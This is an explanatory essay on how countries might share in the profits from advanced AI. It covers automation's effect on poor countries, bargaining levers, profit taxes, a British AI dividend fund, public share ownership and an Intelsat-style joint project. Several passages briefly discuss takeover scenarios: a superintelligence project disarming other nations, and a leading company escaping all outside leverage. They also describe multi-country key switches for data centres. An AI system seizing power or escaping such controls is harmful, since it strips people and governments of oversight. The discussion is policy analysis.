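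Making such goods for export has also been the most successful way for poor countries to become richer. Half a century ago, South Korea built factories even though advisers said its strength was growing rice. The factories first made simple goods that needed many low-paid workers, and later made more complicated ones. The exports paid for imports and brought in taxes, and people learned skills they could use in the next industry. If machines make the simple goods, and companies move production back to rich countries, a poor country may never get the chance to start this way.

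Services are a partial alternative, but Korinek and Stiglitz warn that work a company can send abroad, such as answering customers' calls, may also be easier to automate. They expect automation to affect tourism less.

Inventors also design machines to save on wages that few workers in poor countries earn. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that limits on immigration keep unskilled pay in rich countries high and so give companies too much reason to automate. If a machine replaces workers paid $20 an hour in Ohio, sales there may cover the cost of inventing it. Its maker can then sell copies cheaply in Bangladesh, where they compete with workers who earn far less.

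Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before chatbots became widespread, and they present all this as a serious risk rather than a forecast. They also expect poor countries to benefit from AI that helps farmers choose what to plant or improves health care. Open-weight models make these benefits more likely than they were in 2021. But good medical advice from a cheap model would not replace the lost wages a family had used to buy food.

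One of their proposals would spread new inventions without cash payments. Poor countries could use patented technology for free while the patents still applied in rich countries, where inventors make most of their money. That could help with new drugs, but it would do less for AI, because a company can keep its algorithms secret instead of patenting them.

### What could other countries withhold?

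The Netherlands and Taiwan have the strongest bargaining position of the countries without a leading developer. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. AI would probably take a long time to replace either company. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the United States could use its own influence over the chip supply chain to hold back AI projects elsewhere.

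Countries with minerals may do better than countries with only workers. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, when automation replaces labour, the income of natural resource owners rises at first, because the world produces more and needs more materials. AI could also find ways to use less of a resource, which would reduce the income of countries that export it, so owners of copper mines and oil fields might have very different prospects.

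A country can also threaten to keep an AI company out of its market. A small country's threat is weak, since the company may be worth more than everything the country produces in a year. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, much as European countries act through the European Union. The developing countries would still face opposition from the company's home government, which gains from the company's profits abroad. When the European Union investigated Google, the United States accused it of being anti-American.

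Taxes are a gentler way to use the same power. At present, a company can move profits to a low-tax country by changing what its branches charge each other. Korinek and Stiglitz would instead use a formula to divide its worldwide profit between countries. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in profit and 0.5% of its sales are in Nigeria. Under a formula based on sales, Nigeria could tax $500 million of that profit, raising $150 million at a 30% rate. Nigeria has almost 3% of the world's people, so a formula based on population would raise nearly six times as much. A formula based only on sales favours countries that can already afford to buy a lot.

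If self-improvement made the leading company less dependent on trade, other countries would first lose the leverage they get from controlling market access and taxing local sales. These measures cost a company only what it earns in that country, so a company that no longer needed foreign customers could leave. Countries that supply chip equipment and minerals would keep some leverage for as long as the company wanted more machines. A foreign government could immediately switch off a data centre on its own territory, but the company could prepare by keeping its most important work in its home country.

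Military power could make all of these levers useless. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative, but even a modest chance of it gives other countries a reason to trade their temporary leverage for something more lasting while they can.

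### What could Britain ask for?

Britain, for example, wants to make this exchange. It has many data centres and researchers, but the companies most likely to make enormous profits from AI are American. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private company create value. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of parliament who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, cites a poll in which 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly.

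*We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) lists what the state brings to the bargain, including planning permission, research funding, public datasets and billions of pounds of orders for technology. *Britain must control the value created from our own data* (Gelderd, 2026) makes a similar case about data. A parliamentary committee has also complained that taxpayers were getting poor value from the state's research funding, as *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) had already proposed that firms receiving government help should give shares to a public fund.

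Electricity may be Britain's most valuable offer. Byrne says companies such as Microsoft have had to consider connection dates as late as 2033. If connecting a data centre two years earlier were worth £1 billion to its owner, the government could ask for shares worth somewhat less, and both would gain. If it asked for more, the company could build elsewhere. European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI had paused its Stargate UK data centre project because of energy costs and uncertain regulation.

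The government would also have to choose between a national fund and the communities near data centres. In October, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* (Collins, 2026) described plans for an AI "covenant" that would make data centre developers spend money locally. A company can deduct the money it promises to a nearby town from what it offers the country.

Byrne would build on an existing public fund, Sovereign AI, which buys shares in young companies. Its £500 million is about £7 for each person in Britain. If its value rose a hundredfold, a 4% payout would give each person roughly £29 a year. The gains from the companies it supports may also go abroad. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, found that American owners controlled more than a third of those companies.

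The fund's success would depend on what it owned. A stake in a British data centre might earn steady rent while nearly all the profit from self-improving AI went to the American company using the computers. Britain would do better to ask for shares in that company. *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* (Dina, 2026) reports that American companies dominate the government's AI contracts, so Britain could also ask as a customer. Most poor countries have much less to offer, and they would get nothing from a British fund even if it succeeded.

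### Payments, shares or a joint project?

Worldwide payments under a windfall clause are the simplest design, but a company could avoid them by reinvesting its profits. *The intelligence dividend*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses this by adding a small charge linked to a data centre's electricity meter. The charge would apply whichever companies used the site and whether or not they reported a profit. Both payments would go into a permanent fund that paid an equal dividend to each person.

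The company's home country could also obstruct worldwide payments. A government short of money could tax the profits before the fund got anything, or forbid the company to send them abroad. An early contract would give the fund a legal claim, but the fund would have to defend it in the home country's courts.

Under Bostrom's "Open Global Investment" design, people, companies and governments everywhere could buy shares in the leading AI developer or developers. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize investors' holdings. In one version, anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a responsible AI framework could buy shares with extra votes. No country could hold more than about 20%. Foreign governments would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned.

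Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and doesn't claim to be very sure of it. The world has moved closer to the design since he wrote in 2025, because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. But its founders kept control, so foreign buyers got a claim on its profits but very little say in how it is run.

The obvious objection is that poor people can't afford shares. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. He estimates a Gini coefficient, where higher means more unequal, of about 0.96 if the United States owned the project and every American had an equal stake, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. But the lower figure for shareholdings doesn't mean that poor people would be better off. A poor family in Ohio would do better under American public ownership, and a poor family in Uganda would get almost nothing either way.

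Bostrom's better reply is that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $20 per person to buy 0.1% of a company worth $1 trillion. If the company becomes 100 times as valuable and issues no new shares, the stake is worth $2,000 per person. But the country could also lose the money, and a government with hungry citizens may not want to take that risk, so rich donors might have to pay.

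A deeper problem is that the host country could take the shares back just when they became valuable. To make this difficult, Bostrom suggests that the company could keep some of its data centres and models abroad. Powerful Americans who owned the same kind of shares would also have a reason to defend everyone's property rights. He also suggests making data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them coded messages. If 15 countries had keys and ten had to send messages, any six could stop the data centres by withholding theirs.

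Of these protections, only that switch could work against a host that no longer cared about trade or its reputation, and every data centre would need one. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to need new institutions after that.

The third design is a project that several countries own together. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another, closer to a business, is Intelsat, an organization that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members invested money, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, though in one of its two governing bodies each country had one vote. American dominance declined over time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* takes Intelsat as its main model and includes a draft treaty. The proposed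 project would ideally have a monopoly on developing AGI, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

Bostrom objects that such a project would be slow to set up, hard to protect from spies and unattractive to the companies that now lead. It also wouldn't stop others from competing, just as Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from creating Intersputnik. Intelsat's example partly weakens the objection about speed, since it began under interim agreements and launched its first satellite within a year. But its members weren't asking rich private companies to give up a lead.

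Joint ownership has a financial advantage over ordinary shares. The United States taxes an American company's profits before foreign shareholders receive anything, whereas the members of a joint project could agree on fairer tax treatment. But if each country's return depended on its investment, poor countries would again get little. The treaty would need to reserve part of the project for them, perhaps in proportion to population.

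### What have governments agreed?

As of December 2026, governments don't appear to have made any binding agreement to share the income from AI. Bostrom describes the proposals in the United Nations' 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* as "relatively modest initial steps", such as a scientific panel and programmes to build skills. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. The UN's Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024, includes the aim of extending the benefits of the digital economy to everyone, but it has no legal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty would bind countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and democracy rather than sharing income.

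Experience with foreign aid suggests that countries would only partly meet a voluntary target. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and in 2024 they gave about half of that.

Governments have gone further on taxes, though not for AI in particular. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies and a plan to tax some of the biggest companies' profits where their customers live. Many countries passed the minimum tax into law, but the plan to tax profits where customers live needed a treaty and stalled. President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025, and that June the other members of the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the minimum tax.

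Countries that act alone face similar pressure. Canada was about to collect a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users when Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025. Canada dropped the tax within days. If a rich country with a large market couldn't keep a 3% tax, a poor one would struggle to collect much more from a company that mattered far more to its home government.

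For now, the firmest legal claim a foreigner can have on an AI company's gains is an ordinary share. People in other countries would get a substantial part of the gains if they, or institutions acting for them, acquired shares while the leading countries still needed their chips, minerals, sites and customers. Somebody would have to give the poorest countries a stake, because they can't buy one or bargain for one. The host country would also have to keep honouring foreigners' claims once it no longer needed anything from them, or other countries would need some power over the machines that the host country couldn't take away.
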